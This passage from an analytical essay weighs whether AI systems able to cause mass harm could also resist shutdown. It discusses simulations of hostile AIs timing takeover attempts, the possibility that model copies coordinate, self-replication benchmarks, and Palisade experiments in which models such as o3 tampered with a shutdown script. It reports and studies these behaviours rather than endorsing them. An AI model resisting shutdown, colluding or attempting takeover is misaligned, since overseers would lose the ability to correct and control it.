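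The first attacker also has unusually bad judgement, and systems with bad judgement may lack great destructive power. titotal guesses that the worst forecasters will also be worse at conquering the world. If so, their attacks would do less harm, but the simulation would also be a weaker argument against the claim, which fails only if a system with poor judgement can do enormous harm.

A flawed system that acts too soon is possible if competence is uneven. titotal sees no reason why an AGI could not be superintelligent at mathematics but as bad as a foolish human at geopolitics. He imagines uploading the mind of Bob, a bricklayer with a gambling addiction who is certain that the earth is flat. The upload would count as an AGI because it could attempt any task at the level of a not very bright human, and copies of it could transform the economy. If it tried to take over the world, its false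 beliefs and poor impulse control would probably ruin the attempt.

Bob is too limited to be much of a threat, but very able people can be foolish too. One of titotal's examples is Alfred Russel Wallace, who came up with the theory of evolution at the same time as Darwin and believed in ghosts. An AI with Wallace's gift for biology and an equally mistaken belief about its chances of winning would be a much more dangerous brittle agent than Bob. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* points out that the best performer on one measure is rarely the best on another, even when the two are closely related. The same is true of the worst performer, so the first attacker need not be the weakest system, even if bad judgement usually goes with weakness.

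The simulations also assume hostility. If training removes every hostile system, as some optimists expect, no system will launch the first attack. titotal argues that a well-meaning AI could still cause a catastrophe by mistake, for instance by misreading a label and sending a deadly strain of smallpox to a food laboratory. Such an AI would have no plan to resist shutdown and might be unable to. If it were unable to, it would show more directly than failed conquests do that the ability to cause a catastrophe doesn't imply the ability to resist shutdown.

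### Why a weak system might attack anyway

A system might know that it is weak and still attack, for instance because people are about to replace it. Weak systems are likely to be replaced soonest. titotal adds that a system might also act early because people may discover the plot, public opinion may force a ban on AI, or a stronger AI with different goals may appear and destroy its rivals. One failed attack could also set off others, as the remaining plotters act before the authorities tighten security. Better self-knowledge would not prevent these attacks, since the systems may have judged their situation correctly.

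A system could also accept a very low chance of success. If it values controlling the galaxy ten million times as much as continuing its present work, a one-in-a-million chance of success is worth ten times as much to it as continuing that work. titotal doubts that such fanatical maximisers will exist but thinks milder versions of the same reasoning might.

The remaining reason a system might act too soon is that it overestimates itself, as in titotal's simulations. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested this in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* They offered models a series of nine programming contracts, paying $1 for each success and charging $1 for each failure, and chose the contracts so that a model could complete about half of them. Even after repeated failures, every model kept predicting that it would succeed more than half the time. The models' decisions to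 accept or decline were roughly rational given these overly high predictions. Similarly, titotal's attackers reason sensibly from a bad forecast.

Weaker models may be more overconfident. *Blind Spots* (2026) compared small models with stronger ones on command-line tasks and asked each to predict its success before starting. All overestimated their success rates, with GLM-5.2, the best calibrated, off by 13 percentage points and the small model Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On a harder set of tasks, the gaps grew to 15 and 41 points. This fits titotal's assumption that early, weak systems would forecast worst.

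Programming tasks are very different from conquering the world. Results from them may understate the risk of acting too soon, because a system can practise programming but cannot rehearse a war with humanity. They may also overstate it, since a system could be far more careful with a decision that might end its existence than with a $1 contract. After a few failures in the experiment by Barkan and colleagues, the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 declined many more contracts, although their stated confidence fell only slightly. An AI that was similarly averse to risk might wait even while it overestimated its strength.

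### The case that hostile systems would wait

Sailors planning a mutiny usually keep quiet until they have enough supporters to take the ship. The captain may see no failed mutiny before the successful one, even if the mutineers' strength has grown steadily for months. Some people who expect no warning shots apply the same reasoning to AI. In their view, a system needs to be good at taking over, deceiving people, and judging whether it can take over yet. If it becomes good at deception and self-judgement first, its first takeover attempt will succeed, and nobody will have seen a failed one, even if its abilities grew gradually.

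This argument is sound if the skills arrive in that order. The tests of overconfidence suggest that self-judgement is lagging for now, at least in programming. But Barkan and his co-authors warn that calibration could improve rapidly. In another of their experiments, more capable Claude models were less overconfident, though the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

Mutineers also benefit from acting together. If titotal's thousand systems pooled their estimates and agreed to attack on the average date, their independent errors would almost cancel out and they would attack at ten years. Pooling would not remove an error they all shared. If their errors had a correlation of 0.9, the joint attack would be too early half the time, by an average of about 1.5 years.

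titotal doubts that the systems could hold such an alliance together. Thousands of AIs with different training might include many irrational ones, and even the rational ones could not be sure whom to trust. An AI could gain a lot by betraying the others, and a large conspiracy would give people more chances to discover it. These are good objections to an alliance of very different systems, but copies of one model might find it much easier to predict and trust one another. The conditions that make shared error likely could therefore also make cooperation likely.

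MIRI argues against relying on warning shots in *Will there be warning shots?*, on the companion website for the book *If Anyone Builds It*. It writes that "Superintelligences don't give warning shots," and therefore expects any clear disaster to come from a much dumber AI. Its example is a terrorist who uses AI to create a bioweapon that decimates the population.

With this example, MIRI largely concedes that an AI could be able to cause a catastrophe before it can resist shutdown. An AI that helps to kill a large part of humanity has destructive capability on almost any definition, and nothing in the example requires it to resist shutdown. MIRI and titotal mainly disagree about whether people would learn the right lesson. titotal expects a series of attacks to bring severe restrictions on AI or a complete ban. MIRI fears that AI companies would present the disaster as a reason to build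 better AI for defence.

The disagreement is also partly about what "warning shot" means. Some people reserve the term for a failed attempt to take over the world or for a global catastrophe, while others would include an AI that embezzled money. The attack on the company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 might count under a loose definition but not a strict one. A person can consistently expect many lesser incidents and no failed takeover. The claim about shutdown doesn't require a failed takeover, only mass harm by a system that people then switch off.

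If a system could improve itself from harmless to unstoppable within days, a flawed version might have no time to attack, which would be a more serious problem for titotal's argument. He accepts this but considers such rapid self-improvement extremely unlikely. He adds that AI is improving even without it, so weaker systems might attack before any system reached the point where rapid self-improvement begins.

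One of titotal's own simulations shows a slower version of the same problem. He spread the releases over 50 years, during which the preparation a system needs fell from 100 years to one and the standard deviation of the estimates fell from ten years to 0.1. This time, the AI won. The last system, released in year 50 and needing one more year, would be ready in year 51. The first system would attack before then only if it underestimated its task by about 50 years, or five standard deviations. When he cut the initial requirement from 100 years to 70, an error of about two standard deviations was enough, and the first attack was again premature.

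In the run that the AI won, conquest looked decades away to every weak system, so none of them attacked. Some might still have been able to kill thousands of people while their developers could shut them down. The simulation records only when systems try to take over the world, so it cannot rule out that some could cause a catastrophe before they could resist shutdown.

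## The record of destructive software

Unlike titotal's simulations, ordinary software provides a record of how much harm programs did and how long they lasted. In 2012 a faulty trading program cost its owner hundreds of millions of dollars in under an hour. In 2017 two pieces of malware (software written to do harm) hit computers around the world within weeks of each other. Another, released in 2008, outlasted years of organised efforts to remove it. None of these programs was intelligent, and the most damaging ones did not last the longest.

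### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, a program it used to send orders to stock exchanges malfunctioned. According to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, which regulates US financial markets, a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers, which left an obsolete function in place. That server kept sending orders after it had filled the customers' requests. While processing 212 small customer orders, the program made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion of others it did not own. It lost over $460 million on these positions.

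The program did not hide, copy itself or lock anyone out. Senior employees saw the positions building up as soon as the market opened, but the account that held them mixed trades from several sources, so nobody could quickly tell where they came from. Knight had no procedure for halting the program and stayed connected to the market while its technicians looked for the fault. In one attempted repair, the technicians removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly, and those servers then began to malfunction in the same way.

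People detected the trouble almost at once, but they spent most of the 45 minutes working out what to stop, and the losses mounted in the meantime. At an even rate, the losses would have been about $10 million a minute. Stopping after five minutes would then have limited them to about $50 million, while taking 53 minutes longer than they did would have pushed the total past $1 billion.

Knight could also have acted before the harm began. Starting at 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 automatic e-mails that mentioned the fault before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

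This is a clear case of a program that did great damage with no ability to resist shutdown. The damage was of a fairly mild kind, though, because one trader's loss is partly another's gain. The SEC found that some investors got better prices that morning and others got worse ones. The loss was also less than half of the $1 billion in California's definition of catastrophic risk.

### Billions of dollars in damage from NotPetya

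NotPetya did far more damage. The US and British governments blame the Russian military for this malware, which first hit Ukraine in June 2017 and then spread to companies around the world. It encrypted the data on infected computers and made them useless (Council on Foreign Relations, 2018). The White House put the damage at billions of dollars across Europe, Asia and the Americas (CNN, 2018). The security firm ESET estimated that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). But the Danish shipping company Maersk also had to spend up to $300 million replacing tens of thousands of PCs and servers (Fortune, 2018).

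NotPetya needed no human direction after its release, and no single act ended it, so it is hard to say exactly how long it lasted. However long the outbreak lasted, the harm to the owner of an infected computer was complete once the program had encrypted the data. Stopping NotPetya after that could protect other computers but not restore the data. The United States and Britain publicly blamed Russia nearly eight months later, which may have served justice or deterrence but did not reduce the damage.

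NotPetya is good evidence that a program does not need to withstand a determined response to do billions of dollars in damage. It is weaker evidence that such a program would be easy to shut down. Malware that spreads by itself across thousands of companies cannot be shut off from one place, and a defender of the claim could fairly call that a form of resistance. That argument does not apply to Knight's program, which ran on eight servers in one firm.

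### An accidental off switch

WannaCry also spread by itself, but one person stopped it within hours. It was ransomware, which locks a computer's files and demands payment. On 12 May 2017 it affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017), a report by the National Audit Office, which audits British public spending. In England it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service (NHS) trusts. NHS England estimated that the attack led to more than 19,000 cancelled appointments. Five hospitals had to send some emergency patients elsewhere.

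Before locking a computer, each copy of WannaCry tried to contact an unregistered web domain. If it got an answer, it quit. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher who blogs as MalwareTech, noticed the domain and registered it. He routinely did this with malware to count infected machines, and didn't know it would stop the attack. In *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017), he recalls that an employee at first told him the registration had set off the encryption. He then ran the malware again with and without access to the domain, and found that the registration had stopped the attack.

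Hutchins dates the start of the attack to about 9 a.m. British time. He returned from lunch at about 2:30 p.m. and had registered the domain by 6:23 p.m. The original version therefore spread unhindered for roughly 5.5 to 9.5 hours.

Hutchins believes that WannaCry's makers added the check to make the malware harder to study. Researchers often run suspicious programs in a closed test environment, and some of these environments answer every request, even one for a domain that does not exist, so an answer was a sign of a test. Once the domain existed, every copy that could reach it behaved as if it were in a test. If he is right, a feature meant to hinder researchers made it possible to stop the malware.

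The attack also slowed the response, although WannaCry was not designed to do so and had no ability to resist being stopped. Of the 80 disrupted trusts, 46 had not reported an infection but had, for example, shut down their e-mail and other systems as a precaution. National health bodies then struggled to reach local organisations by e-mail, and staff used telephones and WhatsApp instead. The National Audit Office adds that the NHS had never rehearsed for a national cyberattack, so it was not immediately clear who should lead.

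### Six years of Conficker

Conficker, which appeared in November 2008, was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. It linked the infected computers into a botnet, a network to which its unknown author could send instructions. Each day the infected computers checked a new list of 250 web domains for instructions. Microsoft, security researchers and the companies that manage domain names formed the Conficker Working Group to block these domains before the author could use them.

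The author responded in early 2009 with a version that expanded the daily list to 50,000 domains, spread over more than 100 national and international registries, and let infected computers pass updates directly to one another. The group had less than three weeks to organise blocking in over 100 countries, according to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study funded by the US Department of Homeland Security. It largely succeeded, but *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) concludes that blocking domains does not scale. Each expansion of the list made mistakes more likely and required more organisations to cooperate.

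A year after its release, Conficker was on 5 million to 13 million computers. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that it was still on nearly a million after six years, long after its makers had abandoned it. National campaigns to help people clean their computers had no visible effect. The infections seemed to disappear even more slowly than people replaced their old Windows XP computers.

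Despite its size, the botnet did comparatively little harm. Its best-known use came in April 2009, when it installed a program that sold fake anti-virus software for $50 to $100. Close to a million people paid, and police in several countries later arrested members of the $72 million fraud ring. A researcher interviewed by The Rendon Group said other malware of the time was doing far more tangible damage.

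Conficker shows that a program can survive for years without doing great damage, though it may have been capable of great damage. Some experts thought it could disrupt whole countries or the internet itself, and The Rendon Group credits the Working Group with preventing the author from using Conficker's full potential. The copies survived, but the author mostly lost the ability to command them. The Rendon Group also says that the author "did not seem to have tried his or her hardest".

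The botnet may also have survived partly because it was harmless. Asghari and his co-authors suggest that some internet providers may have judged the neutralised botnet too small a threat to justify helping customers remove it. Providers would have been less willing to tolerate a botnet that was shutting down hospitals. The Working Group organised a worldwide effort, but none of its members had to accept heavy losses, such as those from cutting millions of customers off from the internet.

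The Mozi botnet, which appeared in 2019, infects routers and other connected devices. In late 2023 someone, possibly its own makers or the Chinese authorities, sent the infected devices an update that shut the malware down. In *MoZombie*, Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen found an average of about 12,500 infected devices a day nearly two years later, not far below the roughly 17,000 that other researchers had counted in 2022. Although many observers had thought the botnet was finished, it was still spreading through the same old security holes, with no sign of its maintainers.

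This is a problem for the argument that survival and destruction both draw on general competence. Mozi has almost no competence, and it lasts because there are so many devices that nobody updates. Similarly, Conficker spread through a hole that Microsoft had fixed a month earlier, and about 30% of Windows computers still lacked the fix in January 2009.

### Damage against survival

| Program | Damage | Survival | What ended it |
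|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital's trading program (August 2012) | Over $460 million | About 45 minutes | Its owner stopped it |
| WannaCry (May 2017) | Over 200,000 computers affected; hospitals disrupted | Hours, for the original version | A researcher registered a domain |
| NotPetya (June 2017) | Billions of dollars | No clear end date | No single act |
| Conficker (from November 2008) | A $72 million fraud | More than six years | Nothing ended it completely, though its makers lost control |

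Four famous cases cannot establish a general correlation, and their damage figures measure different things. But there is a reason to expect damage and survival to conflict in malware of this kind. A program that destroys a computer's data alerts the owner, who then wipes or replaces the machine. Maersk got rid of NotPetya's copies when it replaced its PCs and servers. Conficker used little of a computer's processing power or network connection, so the owner might not notice it for years.

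An AI agent might face the same conflict if it had to run on the machines it attacked, but not if it ran on one company's servers and wrecked another's. It would have trouble persisting the way Mozi does. A worm can run on almost any neglected device, whereas a large AI model needs powerful hardware, whose owners are more likely to notice that someone else is using it.

The cases are also very different from the scenarios that worry most theorists. None of the programs made plans or changed its behaviour in response to its opponents. People built and released all of them, though Knight's staff did not mean to release a faulty one. None came close to causing human extinction or a permanent loss of control, and a broken trading program is no evidence of how hard a takeover would be. On mass harm, the record shows that programs with no skill at resisting anyone can cause very large losses.

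### Would an adaptive agent have fixed the flaw?

A defender of the claim may reply that WannaCry failed because it lacked the intelligence to correct an obvious mistake. On this view, an AI agent with the same destructive power would have noticed that its copies were quitting, removed the check and carried on. Hutchins warned that WannaCry's makers could remove the check, and he urged people to update their computers before they did.

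On 15 May, three days after the attack, Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) described a new sample that checked a different domain. Infected computers were trying to reach it about once a second. Check Point registered the domain, which stopped the malware in the same way as before. Whoever made the new version had changed the domain instead of removing the check. People can miss an obvious fix, and so could a brittle AI agent, but it would be unwise to count on that.

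Conficker is a better test of the reply because its author kept changing the worm, which could not adapt on its own. The author released a second version 38 days after the first, and the version with 50,000 domains appeared within three weeks of Microsoft's public announcement of the effort to block the botnet. When the Working Group made small mistakes in March 2009, the author used them to update part of the botnet. An AI agent might make such changes in minutes instead of weeks. But although the changes made suppression much harder, the author, a capable and attentive human, still lost control of most of the botnet to a loose group of companies and volunteers.

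Even a faster agent would have to reach its copies to repair them, and people can attack the channel it uses. The Working Group did this to Conficker by blocking its domains. An update channel can even carry the order to shut down, as happened with Mozi in 2023. Malware that needs no instructions avoids this danger, but its author cannot correct mistakes after releasing it. An agent could avoid both problems by putting a complete copy of itself on every machine, so that each copy could make its own repairs, but then every machine would have to be powerful enough to run it.

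The reply does show that adaptability can increase damage as well as survival. Without its off switch, WannaCry would have locked many more computers. But it had already done damage without being able to repair this flaw. By the time Hutchins registered the domain, the malware had locked computers in hospitals across England, and his discovery did not unlock them. Adaptability would also have made no difference at Knight Capital, where nothing effectively opposed the software for 45 minutes.

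## Laboratory results from narrow design tools

Knight's trading program and WannaCry did their damage directly. A program that designs molecules or genomes only produces a file, and any harm depends on what people do with it. Many such programs are extremely narrow and cannot detect that someone is about to close them.

### Forty thousand molecules in six hours

The best-known example comes from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small US company that uses machine learning to look for new drugs. Its software proposes molecules and scores them, normally marking down any that are likely to be poisonous. For a Swiss conference on the misuse of new technology, the company's researchers made it look for poisonous molecules instead. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) reports that the software proposed about 40,000 molecules that met the researchers'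 threshold in under six hours. These included known chemical weapons and new molecules, some of which the software predicted would be more toxic than the known weapons.

The researchers did not make any of the 40,000 molecules, so nobody knows how many would be as poisonous as predicted, or how many a chemist could make at all. The known weapons on the list suggest that the predictions had some value, but those entries would give a poisoner no new information.

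The software clearly could not resist shutdown. Its destructive capability is much less certain, because nobody took the work beyond a list. Researchers have since built and tested AI-generated designs in the laboratory, though in biology rather than chemistry, and with harmless viruses.

### Sixteen working viruses

Evo 1 and Evo 2 are genome language models, which learn patterns from DNA much as chatbots learn them from text. Evo 2's first designs, for a yeast chromosome and some small bacterial genomes, existed only on a computer (McCarty, *AI-Designed Phages*). A team at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, then used both models to design bacteriophages, or phages, which are small enough to build. These viruses infect bacteria and are harmless to people. The team released its results in 2025 and published them in Science in August 2026 as *Generative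 design of bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026).

The team started with a well-studied phage that has only 11 genes. The models generated thousands of genomes, and the team selected 302 candidates. It managed to build 285 of them, and 16 (5.6%) worked. Seven of the 16 had picked up accidental mutations while the team was building or growing them, and some of these were essential for the virus to function.

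Designs close to a natural virus did best. Three of the five designs with up to 25 mutations that altered a protein worked, compared with 11 of 42 designs with 25 to 50 such mutations and 2 of 14 with 50 to 75. No design with more than 75 worked. The success rates up to that point are still far better than chance. King and colleagues estimate that random mutations would leave only 2.3% of genomes viable even in the group with the fewest mutations. The models had evidently learned something about which changes a virus can tolerate.

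However, nobody could tell which designs would work without building them. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, systems biologist Jordi García Ojalvo considers the biosafety risk lower than with traditional large language models because someone has to test the genomes one by one, and few work.

The experiment also provides little evidence about viruses that infect people. According to Arc Institute's *How We Built the First AI-Generated Genomes* (2025), Evo cannot generate human viral sequences because its developers chose to leave such viruses out of the training data. This limit doesn't show what a model trained on data that included them could do.

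### From a design to a catastrophe

Someone with a design who wants to cause mass harm must still make the substance or organism, produce enough of it, and release it in a way that reaches many people. These steps take materials, equipment and practical skill. They can fail or attract the attention of suppliers or the police. Most people with the necessary skills also don't want to cause mass harm.

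How much a design tool adds depends on which step is the hardest. Let *d*, *m*, *p* and *r* be the chances of succeeding at design, making, production and release, each given success at the steps before it. The chance of completing the whole project is

*d* × *m* × *p* × *r*.

Suppose a hypothetical attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding at each of four steps, one of which is design. The project then has a 6.25% chance of success, and a tool that always produced a perfect design would only double this to 12.5%. If the attacker instead had a 1% chance at design and 50% at each of the other steps, the same tool would raise the chance of success a hundredfold, from 0.125% to 12.5%.

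An existing weapon has already been designed, so better design software would add nothing. An AI system would have to help with the practical work instead.

### Novices in a laboratory

A large trial tested whether chatbots give that kind of help. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the safety filters that screen for dangerous biology. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants used a harmless virus to work on tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence.

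The main test was whether participants could complete three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA, and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

The models may still have helped. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI models did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3%), and more of them got through 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

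The trial was easier than a real attempt in two ways. The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and materials, and participants never had to combine the tasks into one project. But participants had to work alone and could use the models only during sessions, so a determined group might have got more out of the same models.

The result is also more than a year old. GPT-5 became available to participants only about two weeks before the trial ended, and none of them used a model from 2026. Newer models may make fewer of the errors that held participants back, and people may have become better at using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The trial also tested novices, so it doesn't show how much AI would help a skilled team.

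### Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has assessed much newer systems against two thresholds. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model crosses CB-1, which concerns known weapons, if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and deploy chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. A model crosses CB-2, which concerns new weapons, if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need.

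Both definitions concern the help a model gives people. A model could cross either threshold without any ability to resist shutdown. Anthropic separately assesses the risk of models acting against their developers.

As a precaution, Anthropic treated Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities in July 2026, and it has done the same with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Anthropic says it is difficult to be fully confident whether a model passes the threshold. It judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Sonnet 5 would give limited help to people who otherwise couldn't develop such weapons. It is therefore not clear that these findings conflict with the trial of novices.

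By June 2026, no Claude model that Anthropic had assessed had crossed the CB-2 threshold, but the margin was shrinking. That month, Anthropic described its decision on Claude Mythos 5 as "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and it thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it ran without safeguards. A model can evidently be quite useful to a weapons programme and still be below this threshold.

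The wording of CB-2 has also changed. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a tracker of company policies, records that an earlier version focused on helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but it makes findings from before and after it harder to compare.

Anthropic is also judging its own products. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees from the public evidence that this later model probably does not cross CB-2. But it objects that the finding relies heavily on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons, and that no third party checked it. The reviewers also suspect that one automated test understated the model's ability, because they estimate that the human participants had two to ten times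 the model's resources.

Claude models are general-purpose systems that write software and can act as agents, so they are not clear examples of systems that can help with weapons but can't resist shutdown. They do show that a company can find a model dangerous as an assistant without finding that it could escape control.

### Harm after the tool is off

A user can switch off a design tool at any time, but doing so may achieve very little. Suppose a program runs for six hours and its user then spends eight months producing and releasing a pathogen. The program is needed for about 0.1% of that time. If investigators found it on the day of the release and shut it down immediately, the outbreak would still continue.

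A very short *S* in the response-time condition therefore doesn't help once the pathogen is out. A chemical weapon doesn't need the software either, but it doesn't multiply, so the amount people have made limits the damage.

The phage experiments give a harmless example of a biological product changing on its own. The researchers took bacteria that had become resistant to the original phage and exposed them to a mixture of AI-designed phages, which overcame the resistance within a few rounds of growth. Arc Institute reports that the successful viruses combined genetic material from two or three designs. Neither the models nor the researchers had designed those combinations. They arose as the viruses multiplied, so shutting down Evo would not have prevented them.

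An off switch is more useful against someone who depends on a chatbot throughout a project. In the trial of novices, people with access to AI models sent an average of 23 prompts a day. A provider that cut off such a user after two weeks might stop or at least slow the project. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports a roughly similar case, in which Anthropic says it blocked scientists who had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons.

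Companies can also refuse individual requests without shutting a model down. Claude Fable 5.2 blocks most biology research tasks and passes the request to a different model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). These measures work because the model runs on computers that the company controls. If a user has a copy of a design tool on a laptop, its developer cannot block requests or shut it down remotely. The program still cannot resist being shut down, but the people who want to stop it must first find the laptop.

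### Whose capability is it?

A defender of the claim can object that the destructive capability in all these cases belongs to the person using the tool. A chemist who reads a list of poisons is dangerous because she is a chemist, and holding books about explosives does not give a library destructive capability.

One way to test the objection is to ask how often the attacker would have succeeded without the tool. Suppose a tool raises an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 1.4% and never ruins an attempt that would otherwise have worked. Of every 14 attackers who succeed with the tool, 10 would have succeeded anyway, so most of the capability is their own. If the tool instead raises the chance from 1% to 20%, 19 of every 20 successful attackers would have failed without it, and it is hard to attribute the capability to the attacker alone.

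The trial of novices looks more like the first case, if its estimate of a 1.4-fold improvement is roughly right and applies to weapons, which is far from certain. Anthropic judged that its models had not reached CB-2, which describes something closer to the second case. The objection is therefore fairly strong against the narrow tools and older chatbots that researchers have tested in laboratories, but it would be much weaker against a model that could replace a scarce specialist.

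The defender might instead treat the person and the tool as a single system. That system can resist shutdown to some extent, but only because the person can hide the computer, make copies and lie to the police. Better chemistry software would make the system more destructive without making it any harder to shut down, so this objection gives no reason to expect destructive ability and resistance to shutdown to grow together.

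If the objection is right, the claim that any system able to cause a catastrophe can also resist shutdown can hold only for systems that act alone. Whether or not the objection is right, a system does not have to hold off suppression until the catastrophe is complete, because a pathogen can keep spreading without the tool or the person who released it. These results do not refute the prediction about order of arrival, because an untested list of molecules, 16 harmless viruses and an inconclusive trial do not show that any AI system has yet provided the means of mass harm.

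## Tests of frontier models

Unlike a molecule generator, a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models) can write software and work on a computer for hours, so it could in principle be both destructive and hard to stop. Evaluators have mostly tested these two traits separately. Some tests measure how much damage a model could do to a computer network, and others measure whether it could copy itself, hide, or keep running while people try to stop it.

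### Attacks on undefended networks

The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government, tests models on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A full attack takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that it would take humans 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

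A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts, a model that succeeds in three could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the difference between three and six could be luck.

The newer version of Mythos Preview also completed AISI's other simulated network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. This network is a more relevant test of the ability to cause mass harm because it includes operational technology, the computers that control physical machinery. The earlier version never reached those computers because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems.

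None of this amounts to destructive capability on the scale of California's threshold. AISI had already given the models network access and told them to attack. It concludes that Mythos Preview can at least attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it has access. Taking over one such network would rarely cost $1 billion or kill anyone. NotPetya and WannaCry were so damaging because they hit thousands of organisations, and AISI did not test whether a model could do that.

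### What defenders would change

AISI's test networks had no active defenders, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore says it can't be sure that Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

An invented example shows how much defenders could matter. Suppose an agent must complete 32 steps and can try each one as often as it likes. Each try works with probability *p*, and defenders notice each failed try with probability *a*. The agent's chance of completing a step before anyone notices a failure is

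*p* / (1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)),

and its chance of completing the whole attack unnoticed is this number raised to the power of 32.

| Chance that a try works | No defenders | Defenders notice 5% of failures | Defenders notice 20% of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 21% | 0.3% |
| 90% | 100% | 84% | 49% |

The clumsy agent and the skilled one both always finish when there are no defenders. When defenders are fairly alert, the skilled agent finishes unnoticed about half the time and the clumsy one almost never does. Tests on undefended networks can therefore overstate how much damage a model would do in the real world. They also hide differences between models, as AISI points out, and it plans to add active defences to its future tests.

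The table gives some support to the view that destructive capability and the ability to resist shutdown grow together. The skilled agent makes fewer mistakes, so it leaves less for anyone to notice, even though nobody has taught it to hide. But an agent that defenders notice at step 30 may still finish before they can stop it. It would then have done the damage without staying hidden or resisting anyone.

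### Tests of self-replication

A system that copied itself to other machines might survive even if its developer deleted the original. *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests from AISI, divides self-replication into four parts: obtaining money and computing power, getting hold of the model's weights, installing the model on new machines, and staying there. It has 86 tasks in 20 groups. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of the groups, but in only nine on the hardest version of each group's tasks. The models tended to struggle with the identity checks that some services require and with setting up copies that would last.

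Those scores count a task as solved if any one of ten attempts works. If the attempts are independent, a model with only a 6.7% chance of success on each attempt can score 50%. This is a sensible way to test whether a model has a skill, but it is much less informative about a system that people are hunting, because each failed identity check would leave a trace for them to follow.

In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), AISI reported that models' success rate on its self-replication evaluations rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% two years later. It cautioned that the tests are simplified and controlled, and that passing them does not mean a model could replicate under real conditions. One reason is that a real attempt fails if any part fails. A model with an independent 60% chance at each of RepliBench's four parts would complete all four in about 13% of attempts.

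Making money also seems to be much harder outside a simplified test. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.7 was given $5,000 and four days of internet access and told to make as much money as possible. Over four runs it made nothing. A rogue AI that earned nothing and had to rent its own computers would soon run out of money, although it might steal computing power or find a human to pay for it.

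### Palisade's shutdown experiments

The best-known experiments on shutdown come from Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish gave models a series of easy maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down when the model asked for the next problem. A small program on the same computer carried out the shutdown, and the model could change that program.

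OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions told it to allow the shutdown, it interfered in 7 of 100. The team also tested newer models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in some versions of the experiment a model interfered in up to 97% of runs. The rates depended heavily on the wording of the instructions, including how clearly they told the model to allow the shutdown and whether they suggested it had a reason to preserve itself.

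These rates measure how willing the models were to interfere with shutdown. The o3 model had the same skills when it interfered in 79 runs as when it interfered in 7, and only its instructions had changed. The researchers had also put the shutdown program where the model could access it. They didn't check on the model or try to stop it in any other way, though they could have ended any run from outside. The experiments therefore don't test whether a model could get past even a casual check.

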